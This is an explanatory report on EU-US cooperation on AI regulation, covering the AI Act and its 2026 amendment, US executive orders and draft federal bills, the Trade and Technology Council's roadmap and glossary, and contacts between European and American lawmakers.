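# EU-US cooperation on AI regulation and the influence of US executive statements on AI safety

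## How the EU and the US make AI rules, and who can commit each side

The European Union (EU) and the United States have tried since 2021 to bring their rules for artificial intelligence (AI) closer together. Ministers have met in a joint council, lawmakers have stayed in contact, technical experts have worked on common terms and tests, and trade negotiators have argued over European digital law. The EU has one binding law on AI, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The United States has no general federal law on AI, so national policy comes largely from the president and those who act for the president.

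The EU and the US make AI rules differently, which limits what each side can promise the other. A European official can offer to change the AI Act but does not control the votes needed to pass the change. An American president can change federal policy quickly, but the next president can reverse it just as quickly.

### How the EU makes a law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can propose EU laws. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both can amend the text, and both must approve the same version for it to become law. An EU "regulation", such as the AI Act, applies in every member state without further national legislation. In the US, a "regulation" is a rule that a federal agency writes under a statute.

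The 2026 amendment of the AI Act took a little over eight months, even with a deadline approaching. The Commission proposed the amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, the institutions reached a political deal on 7 May, and both Parliament and ministers adopted the text in June, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for the leasing industry. Publication came on 24 July, which the law firm Garrigues noted was late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before some of the duties it postponed would have begun.

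### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, and the European Commission describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of faces from the internet, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The ninth, which lawmakers added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

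The next tier, high-risk systems, has two groups. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or examining visa claims. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. Before selling either kind, providers must assess and reduce risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Below this tier, the Act mainly requires transparency, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. Most AI used in the EU, such as spam filters, carries no new duties.

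Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Their providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a class defined partly by how much computation went into training. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate risks at EU level (Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.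 Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 to show that they comply.

Using a banned practice can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Most other breaches carry a ceiling of €15 million or 3%. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, gives a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% for supplying false information to the authorities. The European Commission itself can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%, according to its *Article 101* summary, and 3% is €3 billion for a company with €100 billion in yearly sales.

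The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved several of the dates set in 2024, but much published guidance still gives the old ones. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duties on staff knowledge of AI |
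| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; EU supervisory bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement, including over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a "sandbox", a supervised test environment, in operation |
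| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products |

Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* (2024) reproduces the original text, which set 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2027 for the products. Companies therefore gained sixteen months for the sensitive uses and twelve for the products. Lawmakers said they moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

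National authorities and the AI Office, a department of the Commission, share enforcement. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrections. Since the amendment, it also has sole charge of most AI systems built by the maker of the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. As a result, the AI Office, rather than the authorities of the 27 member states, largely supervises the major American chatbots. Several member states had not yet named their authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared. The AI Office has begun to use its position, and in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

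### How the US makes rules, and what federal law exists

In the United States, Congress passes statutes. A bill needs a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. It then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Federal agencies write regulations, but only where a statute gives them the power. The president directs most of those agencies, often by executive order. The fifty states also pass their own laws, which apply except where federal law preempts, or overrides, them.

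Congress has made little use of its power to regulate AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate AI and no broad prohibitions, only narrower provisions. *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the law firm Brooks Pierce, still found no comprehensive federal law on developing or deploying AI.

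The US does have federal statutes on AI. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 set up an office to coordinate research, as PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) notes. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated in November, also covers the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, and the AI provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Older laws on consumer protection, discrimination and product liability apply to AI too. But federal statutes contain no counterpart to the core of the EU's AI Act, which sets general risk classes, requires evaluation of the most capable models, and empowers a regulator to fine their makers for skipping it.

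Much of US federal AI policy comes from executive orders, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for state legislators. The president signed the most recent major order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June 2026 without a vote in Congress. It directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts. The president was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former "AI czar", raised concerns. An analysis by the lobbying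 firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes the version he signed as scaled back, with a voluntary review of new models and no new mandatory rules.

Congress may still pass a federal AI law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state laws, but it goes further by imposing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Smith thinks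 a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are possible, while the patchwork of state laws continues (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

Joseph Dunne, a professor at George Washington University, thinks people overstate the difference between the EU and US approaches. At a conference summarised in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026), he argued that both sides set up safety bodies and rely on technical standards, and that some US states now legislate much as Europe does, despite a presidential order against such laws. This seems fair as an account of what the rules contain, but it helps less in working out who can make a deal. A state can bind companies that do business there, but the US Constitution bars it from making treaties, and Congress can override its laws.

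### A ladder of commitment

Promises about AI rules range from treaties to remarks made on stage, and press reports often treat them alike. The table ranks them roughly by how hard they are to undo.

| Form | Who can make it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | US: the president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. EU: the Council, usually with Parliament's consent, after the Commission has negotiated | The parties, under international law | Either party, after the notice period in the treaty, often six months or a year |
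| Statute (in the EU, a regulation or directive) | US: Congress and the president. EU: Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Everyone within its scope; an EU directive binds member states, which then pass national laws | The same institutions, by a new law: months at best, often years. Courts can also annul it |
| Rule under a statute | US: an agency. EU: the Commission, by a "delegated act" | Those whom the statute covers | US: the agency, through a new public procedure, often a year or more. EU: the Commission, by a new act, usually within months |
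| Executive order | The US president alone | Federal agencies | The president or a successor, in a day. Courts can block it |
| Joint statement | Leaders, ministers or senior officials of both sides | Nobody in law | Either side, at once |
| Speech | The office-holder who gives it | Nobody in law | The speaker or a successor, at once |
| Company promise | The company's leadership | Nobody in law, unless a contract or regulator gives it force | The company, at once |

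US presidents conclude many "executive agreements" with foreign governments without seeking the Senate's consent. These agreements can bind the country internationally, but one that rests only on the president's own powers cannot change a statute, and a later president can usually withdraw.

The EU has no real equivalent of the US executive order. A delegated act comes closest, since the Commission writes it alone, but it can only supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts. Under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts from the day after the decision is published, although acts already in force remain valid. The Commission can need the Council's approval even to sign a non-binding text, as the EU's Court of Justice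 ruled in 2016 in a case about a document with Switzerland.

A Commission president who wants to offer Washington a less strict AI Act can propose an amendment, issue guidance on how to read the Act, and use some discretion over which cases to pursue, but amending the Act takes a vote. A US president can act quickly, but only within the powers his agencies already have. President Trump issued his June 2026 order under the authority given to him by "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Where those laws contain no power to test or license AI models, an order cannot create one. An order also may not outlast the president who issued it. President Biden's successor revoked his 2023 order on AI safety, summarised in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development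 and Use* (2023), after less than fifteen months.

Statutes can also change, and the EU's 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties before they had ever applied. But lawmakers made the change in public over eight months and wrote the new dates into law, so companies and foreign governments could see it coming and plan for it. The two versions of the June order were twelve days apart, and nobody outside the White House could have planned for the change.

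The same company promise can have different legal force in the US and the EU. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can treat a false public claim as deceptive, but this power helps little once a company has openly withdrawn its promise. In the EU, a company under formal investigation over an AI system that the AI Office supervises may offer commitments to settle the case. Since July 2026 the AI Office has been able to make those commitments binding by decision. A company that then breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and further penalties for each day of delay. Signing the Code of Practice is a weaker commitment. EU lawmakers described such codes in the amendment as having limited legal effect, and signing does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. The duties underlying the Code apply whether or not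 the company signs.

### Two meanings of "executive"

"Executive" is ambiguous in this field. In government, it means the branch that carries out the laws, which in the United States consists of the president and the agencies. In business, it means a senior manager, such as the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic. A headline about "US executives" calling for AI safety rules could refer to either.

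An executive statement here means a speech, order, accord or official letter from the president or from people who act for the president. Industry leaders are the heads and senior representatives of companies that develop or supply AI. The same words can have quite different effects depending on which group uses them. If the president declares that frontier models, the most capable of their time, need outside testing, he can instruct his agencies to act on it the same day. An industry leader who declares it can directly arrange testing only for one company's models, and the company may later stop. If a European negotiator quotes the head of an AI company in support of a common rule, the quote shows what that company says it wants but does not commit the US government.

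## The Trade and Technology Council and the work on common terms and tests

The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was the main channel for EU-US cooperation on AI between 2021 and 2024, and most of what it produced on AI was non-binding joint statements. EU and US leaders created it at a summit on 15 June 2021. Its ministers met six times, in Pittsburgh (September 2021), Paris-Saclay (May 2022), College Park near Washington (December 2022), Luleå in Sweden (May 2023), Washington (January 2024) and Leuven in Belgium (April 2024). The US secretary of state, secretary of commerce and trade representative chaired it with European Commission vice-presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis.

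Ten working groups of officials did the work between meetings. AI went to the group on technology standards, so officials treated it more as a problem of definitions and measurement than of law. This suited both sides because the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the US had no comparable bill, and neither wanted to reopen its domestic choices in a trade forum. At Paris-Saclay, the ministers said they would write a joint roadmap for evaluating AI systems and managing their risks.

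### How the TTC produced a text

Experts from both sides wrote the technical document, while negotiators wrote the statement that ministers would issue with it. The host prepared the first draft of the statement. The Commission then negotiated with the US government for the EU, consulted the member states and asked the Council of the EU to endorse the result, as the Commission explained in *Intention to negotiate a non-binding instrument (NBI)* (Council of the European Union, 2023). In the US, the president's departments could agree on the text among themselves, without a vote in Congress.

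The EU's preparation for the Luleå meeting took eight weeks. According to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2023), the Commission announced its plan on 4 April 2023, received authority to negotiate on 25 April and circulated a draft on 3 May. Six specialist committees, on subjects from trade to cybersecurity, then commented on it. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, coordinated the work and could let the Commission make late changes to accommodate the US, provided they did not alter the substance.

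The College Park meeting of December 2022 went less smoothly. The early dates below come from the Council of the European Union's *Submission of the (draft) EU-US Joint Statement* (2022), and the dates of the ambassadors' meetings come from the Council's *Summary Record* (2023).

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October | The Commission tells the Council of the EU that it plans a joint statement |
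| 26 October | The Commission briefs the ambassadors |
| 18 November | The Commission circulates a first draft, with the AI roadmap attached |
| 29 November | A revised draft follows, with unsettled passages in brackets |
| 30 November | The ambassadors discuss it and ask for a new text |
| 1 December | The ambassadors examine a second revision and again ask for a new text |
| 2 December | A third revision is on the agenda, but the item is withdrawn |
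| 5 December | All member states approve the third revision in writing; the ministers meet and issue the statement |

The last step was a written vote that opened and closed on 5 December, the day of the meeting, and every government voted in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2022). The approved text has the same document number as the one withdrawn three days earlier, so the withdrawal does not seem to have led to further redrafting.

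### What the ambassadors objected to

According to the official minutes, the ambassadors sent the draft back for revision twice but never voted it down. A copy of the draft of 29 November, hosted by the news service Table.Media, nevertheless has the word "rejected" in its file name. The minutes do not record why the ambassadors sent the draft back, so their objections have to be inferred from changes to the text and press reports of the time.

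US subsidies are the most likely cause. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress had passed that August, offered generous tax breaks for green technology, and European governments feared it would draw factories to the US. On 23 November the Commission told the ambassadors about a joint task force on the dispute. The task force had met three times without concrete progress, according to two European sources cited in Agence Europe's *Europeans get impatient over US Inflation Reduction Act*.

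The wording on subsidies changed with each draft. In the 18 November version, the two sides aimed at "a coordinated approach to government support to avoid distortions". By 29 November, the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) had replaced that phrase with a bracketed placeholder for the task force's results and a "commitment to address EU concerns". The ambassadors were being asked to approve the statement before the passage that mattered most to them had been written. A draft of 1 December, seen by the Reuters reporter Foo (2022) and described in *U.S., EU to address Inflation Reduction Act fears constructively*, replaced the placeholder with an acknowledgement of the EU's concerns and a promise to address them constructively, but included no specific measures.

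China may have been another sticking point. The draft of 29 November had a bracketed passage on studying Chinese industrial policy and reducing dependence on China, and much of it was still in the draft that Foo saw two days later. The evidence is firmer for the following year. Several member states asked the Commission to revise the Luleå draft's language on China and on investment abroad (Agence Europe's *EU and Washington try to find right language on China's uncompetitive practices*). The ambassadors approved the text on 30 May 2023, the day before the ministers met, after Washington agreed to drop some of the references (Agence Europe's *EU27 get agreement on softening language on China in joint statement*).

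There was open discontent within the Commission too. Both November drafts listed Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, among the participants at College Park. His aide told Foo that Breton stayed away because the agenda gave only two hours to matters of concern to European businesses. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) does not name him.

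The dispute over subsidies for batteries and cars was not about AI, but it delayed the AI roadmap because the roadmap was part of the same package.

### The Joint Roadmap of December 2022

The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is a seven-page work plan, not counting its appendix. It begins by acknowledging that the two sides had not agreed on the central questions of AI regulation: who should be responsible for assessing risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation against voluntary measures. The roadmap leaves these questions open and sets out technical work that would be useful whatever the answers.

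The work on common terms and tests has three parts. One is a set of shared definitions for terms such as risk, harm, bias, robustness and safety. If an American testing laboratory and a European regulator mean different things by "robustness", the regulator can make little use of the laboratory's results.

The EU and US also planned to work together on standards and tools. A technical standard might specify how to test a system for bias or what records its maker should keep. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the legal duties they cover. American companies therefore have a strong interest in whether the European standards resemble the international ones they already use. The two sides said they would use international standards as a basis for their own rules "as appropriate", in line with World Trade Organization principles, and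 look for gaps in the standards under development. They also planned a public online repository of metrics and methods for measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy.

The roadmap's remaining strand is monitoring risks. It proposes a tracker that would sort known and emerging risks by context and type of use, drawing on data from real incidents. It also proposes "interoperable" tests, whose results both sides could use. The roadmap recognises that this would be hard, because an accuracy score alone cannot show whether a system is fit for use. That also depends on where the system operates and what harm a mistake would do. A system that is right 95% of the time might be fine for sorting holiday photos but unacceptable for reading medical scans. The roadmap, dated the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, also mentions the complex behaviour and "emergent capabilities" of large models.

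Three expert groups were to carry out the work, one for each strand. Their short-term tasks, mostly preparatory, were to map existing terms, survey standards, set criteria for choosing tools and decide on a method for tracking risks. Filling the repository and building benchmarks were long-term aims. The plan includes no budget and no dates for either stage.

The draft of 29 November marks two remaining disagreements over the AI text, and the EU prevailed on both. The commitment to international standards opened with a reservation for each side's legal system. The US wanted to limit this reservation to matters of standardisation, but the final text leaves it general. In the passage on the repository, the EU wanted to say that the choice of metrics would not constrain either side's "regulatory" activities, and the final text includes that word. Both outcomes protected the EU's freedom to finish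 the AI Act as it liked. The points were small, and the fact that there were only two suggests that the roadmap required little of either side.

### The joint list of terms

The vocabulary group finished first. In May 2023 the TTC published a list of 65 AI terms, with definitions drawn from European, American and international documents, and it published an updated edition in April 2024.

The experts included both the European and American meanings of "trustworthy AI" in their joint entry. The European meaning came from an expert group that advised the Commission in 2019, and it requires AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The American meaning came from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It lists characteristics of a system, such as being valid and reliable, safe, secure, explainable,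 privacy-enhanced and fair. The NIST framework is voluntary, and the roadmap's appendix describes it as "law- and regulation-agnostic". Engineers can use the joint entry without difficulty, but an unlawful system could count as trustworthy under the American meaning and not under the European one.

The roadmap also singled out "risk" as a term that needed a common understanding. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The NIST framework combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad. A bank that follows NIST can weigh a lending model's expected benefits against its errors in one risk assessment. Under the AI Act, the bank has to assess how the model could harm applicants, and gains elsewhere do not reduce that harm.

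The two sides also define AI slightly differently. Both based their definitions on wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but they used different versions. The 2020 US statute follows an older version, in which a system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The AI Act follows the OECD's 2023 revision, which adds "content" to the list of outputs and so clearly covers chatbots and image generators. The revision also allows for implicit objectives, such as those a model picks up in training.

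A glossary is of modest use to companies and officials, who can learn from it that a familiar word has a different meaning across the Atlantic. It cannot remove differences of this kind, because courts and regulators apply the definition in their own law.

### Luleå, May 2023: generative AI and a promised code

When the ministers met in Luleå, ChatGPT had been public for six months, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was the main subject in technology policy. All the co-chairs attended, and this time Breton did too, according to the *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023). The ministers reported that the three expert groups were at work and had mapped each side's part in developing international AI standards. They also released the list of terms and agreed to place special emphasis on generative AI in the roadmap work.

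At the press conference, Vestager announced that the EU and the US would draw up a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies and said a draft would be ready within weeks. She argued that the code could fill a gap, since the models were already in use while the AI Act was still under negotiation and would not apply for years. She hoped that other democracies would join.

The TTC never issued such a code. The G7 took up the idea and published a code for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The G7 also includes Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, which makes it closer to the broad coalition Vestager had described. But the TTC lost its only AI work aimed directly at the conduct of companies, and went back to working on terms and measurement.

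### Leuven, April 2024: two new bodies start to talk

The next meeting was postponed from December 2023 to the end of January 2024 and ended without a joint statement. By then, the EU and the US were each building an institution that could do some of the testing described in the roadmap.

The US announced its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and placed it within NIST. The institute was meant to develop ways to test advanced models and to study their risks. It could not compel companies to do anything and worked through agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024.

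In Leuven the two bodies briefed each other on their mandates and agreed to start a dialogue. They planned to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends, and the ministers linked this exchange to the 2022 roadmap. The first session, in July 2024, covered watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for public purposes such as weather modelling. In November 2024 both bodies took part in the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which the US hosted in San Francisco.

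The dialogue was a better idea than another expert group because it connected the people who would run the tests and did not depend on ministers meeting. Its weakness was that the partners had unequal powers to act on a result. If a shared test showed that a model was dangerous, the AI Office would eventually have legal powers over the provider, while AISI could only tell the company and hope that it acted. An American company might also hesitate to show its model to AISI if it expected the findings to reach a European regulator. The partners would have needed confidentiality rules to go much beyond general science, and the commitment made in Leuven was an early step that fell well short of that.

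The table compares what the TTC promised on AI with what had come of it by then.

| Promise | Result by the Leuven meeting |
|---|---|
| Three expert groups | At work by May 2023 |
| Shared terms | 65 terms in 2023, updated in 2024 |
| Survey of international standards | Mapping of each side's participation reported in May 2023 |
| Public repository of metrics and methods | No joint repository published |
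| Tracker of AI risks | No joint tracker published |
| Interoperable tests | No joint test published; the new dialogue was meant to help |
| Voluntary code of conduct | Passed to the G7 |

The groups finished the work that officials could do by comparing documents. They did not carry out the plans to build and maintain something together, which would have taken staff, money and agreement on method.

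### After January 2025

The TTC held its last ministerial meeting in Leuven. A pause was natural around the European elections of June 2024 and the American election that November, but the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, did not revive the TTC. The council had no treaty, no permanent secretariat and no duty to meet, so it lapsed once one side stopped calling meetings. In 2026 officials discussed a separate digital dialogue, which grew out of the trade dispute over European digital rules.

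In June 2025 the secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and presented the change as a break with that practice. Much of the technical work continued. CAISI was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to examine AI systems from rival countries.

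Lutnick instructed CAISI to represent American interests abroad and to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technology by foreign governments. This part of the mandate was new, and it matters most for Europe. He did not name the EU, but the AI Act is the most obvious example of a foreign law that regulates American AI companies. He also wanted CAISI to help secure American dominance of international AI standards, whereas under the roadmap the EU and the US were to lead on standards together.

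The dialogue agreed in Leuven had produced no published joint evaluation before AISI changed, and the AI Office's partner now had orders to resist the kind of rules the AI Office exists to enforce. Technical exchange is still possible in principle, because a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is equally useful whether or not the body using it wants regulation. But an agency that expects to argue against its partner's law will be careful about which methods it endorses, since the partner could make them legal requirements.

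### Useful or empty?

Opinions on the TTC were divided well before it lapsed, sometimes within a single statement. After College Park, the EU and US claimed "tangible progress" on every strand in an eleven-page joint statement (Agence Europe's *EU and Washington note tangible progress*). Bernd Lange, the German Social Democrat who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, counted the AI roadmap among the concrete results. He thought it confirmed that the two sides meant to set global standards together, while views on AI differed widely around the world. He complained, however, about trade (European Parliament's *Trade Committee Chair welcomes TTC outcomes, misses trade results*). Myron Brilliant, head of international affairs at the US Chamber of Commerce, similarly applauded the progress on AI but said in the same statement that he was increasingly concerned about what the TTC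 could achieve (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Welcomes TTC Progress and Urges Greater Ambition* (2022)).

The case for the TTC is largely that it put officials in regular contact. Before 2021, those writing the AI Act and those writing the NIST framework had no regular forum of this kind. The TTC brought them together while both texts were still open to change, and got them to write down where they differed. It also required few resources. Critics who call it empty can point to the table above. In nearly three years the TTC produced a glossary, a survey and a plan, and changed no rule on either side. The roadmap was written to rule out such changes, with a sentence protecting each side's regulatory activities.

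The TTC failed as a way to negotiate common rules, but its members had never given it the authority to do that. Its plan for preparing common tests was right, but the work stopped early. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in July 2026 that the two sides were underusing the institutions they had. That seems right for AI testing, and the problem has grown since Leuven. The AI Office can now enforce the duty to evaluate the most capable models, while CAISI tests models from some of the same companies under voluntary agreements. Without a shared method, a developer may have to show the same thing twice, and two governments may reach different conclusions about one model without knowing whether the model or the test accounts for the difference.

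## How European and American lawmakers deal with each other

Officials in the TTC could agree on what a term meant, but unlike lawmakers, they could not put the definition into EU or US law. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) have met members of the US House of Representatives regularly since 1972, and they have discussed AI since at least 2021. So far the meetings have produced joint statements and personal contacts but no matching legislation. The US laws closest to the AI Act's rules for advanced models come from state legislatures, which are not part of the formal dialogue.

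### What lawmakers can do that officials cannot

Unlike officials, who can only promise to recommend a change in the law, lawmakers can vote for one. Even so, an MEP who picks up an idea in Washington usually has to fit it into an existing Commission proposal. A member of Congress can introduce a bill at any time, but most bills never get out of committee. A delegation from either legislature speaks only for the lawmakers taking part.

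Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. The European Parliament can invite the head of a company to a hearing but cannot compel anyone to come.

Lawmakers can also copy each other's text without a meeting or an agreement. The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI law used the European category of "high-risk" systems and set separate duties for those who build them and those who use them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had her state's law on frontier models rewritten to follow California's.

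### The Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue

The formal channel is the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue (TLD), which the two sides launched in 1999. The European side has a standing delegation and a steering committee, according to the European Parliament's *A bridge between two houses*. The American side is usually an ad hoc group whose membership depends on the agenda. It forms around a co-chair, currently Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Only the House takes part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Congress and the European Parliament*. The Senate's absence is a serious gap for AI, because bills must also pass the Senate, and the main congressional effort on AI in 2023 was based there.

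The meetings are small, and their results are general. Eleven MEPs and seven House members attended the one in Warsaw in June 2025, according to the European Parliament. The joint statement of November 2024, which the Belgian MEP Sophie Wilmès published as *89th Transatlantic Legislators Dialogue* (2024), commits both sides to "human-centric" AI, more spending on cybersecurity and the training of more experts. Lawmakers could comply with it without changing any bill. It also calls for stronger digital cooperation through the TTC, which had already held its last ministerial meeting.

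The most recent session took place in Nicosia on 19 and 20 June 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides meets US lawmakers to discuss strategic ties and regional developments* (2026). Two conservative MEPs welcomed its joint statement and highlighted foreign interference, the Middle East and critical minerals, but did not mention AI rules (ECR Group's *ECR MEPs Kanko and Mularczyk*).

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained that the EU and the US lacked "anything approaching effective legislative dialogue" (*It's time for Congress to commit to better U.S.-EU relations*, 2024). An opinion article in The Hill proposed bringing in senators, hiring formal staff and setting goals for each exchange. Staff would probably help most with AI, since lawmakers' aides negotiate much of the technical wording between meetings.

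### First contacts and the letter of April 2023

Much of the early contact on AI went through Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who became one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. In 2021 he approached Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, to hear American views on how AI would affect workers, industry and society (Roll Call's *Europe’s approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023)). That November, Tudorache and five other MEPs from a special committee on AI spent four days in Washington looking for "areas of potential regulatory convergence" (Agence Europe's *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation*).

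Lawmakers also wanted a place in the TTC. When the TTC first met, IEU Monitoring published a call for a parliamentary branch in which the European Parliament and Congress would work to align their rules. After a visit to Washington, Bernd Lange, the chair of the Parliament's trade committee, reported in his *Transatlantic update* that lawmakers from both sides hoped to attend the next ministerial meeting, even informally. The TTC remained a forum for ministers and officials.

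Interest was much weaker in Congress than in the Parliament. McNerney told Roll Call that attendance at caucus meetings fell "pretty significantly" after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Tudorache thought that only a handful of American lawmakers followed the subject until ChatGPT came out.

On 17 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, twelve MEPs from five political groups wrote an open letter to the leaders of the EU and the US. The date comes from Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. The signatories included Tudorache and his fellow lead negotiator, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei. They were responding partly to a call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The MEPs shared some of the institute's concerns but distanced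 themselves from its "more alarmist statements".

*A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) asked President Joe Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit to agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. It asked the leaders of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council to settle a draft agenda at their next meeting. It also argued that involving the European Parliament and Congress was "critical for transposing governing principles into regulation", and promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built.

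Biden and von der Leyen did not convene the summit. The TTC met in Luleå six weeks later, where Vestager announced the plan for a voluntary code. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced his own summit, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. Von der Leyen and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, attended, but the two legislatures had no formal role. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the British plan.

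The MEPs did deliver the part they controlled. Parliament added duties for foundation models to its version of the AI Act in June 2023, and the final law contains rules for general-purpose models.

### Congress takes an interest, September 2023

Tudorache returned to Washington in September 2023, while the Parliament was negotiating the final text with the member states. He met people working on AI in Congress, the White House and the State Department. In Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023), he said he had found a "driving energy in Congress that I never saw before". He also said the Senate's working group, led by the Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer, was having the conversations the EU had held three years earlier.

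Differences in timing limited what contacts between European and American lawmakers could achieve. In 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still easy to change, few in Congress were interested. By 2023 many were, but the European Parliament had already adopted its position and Congress had no comparable bill.

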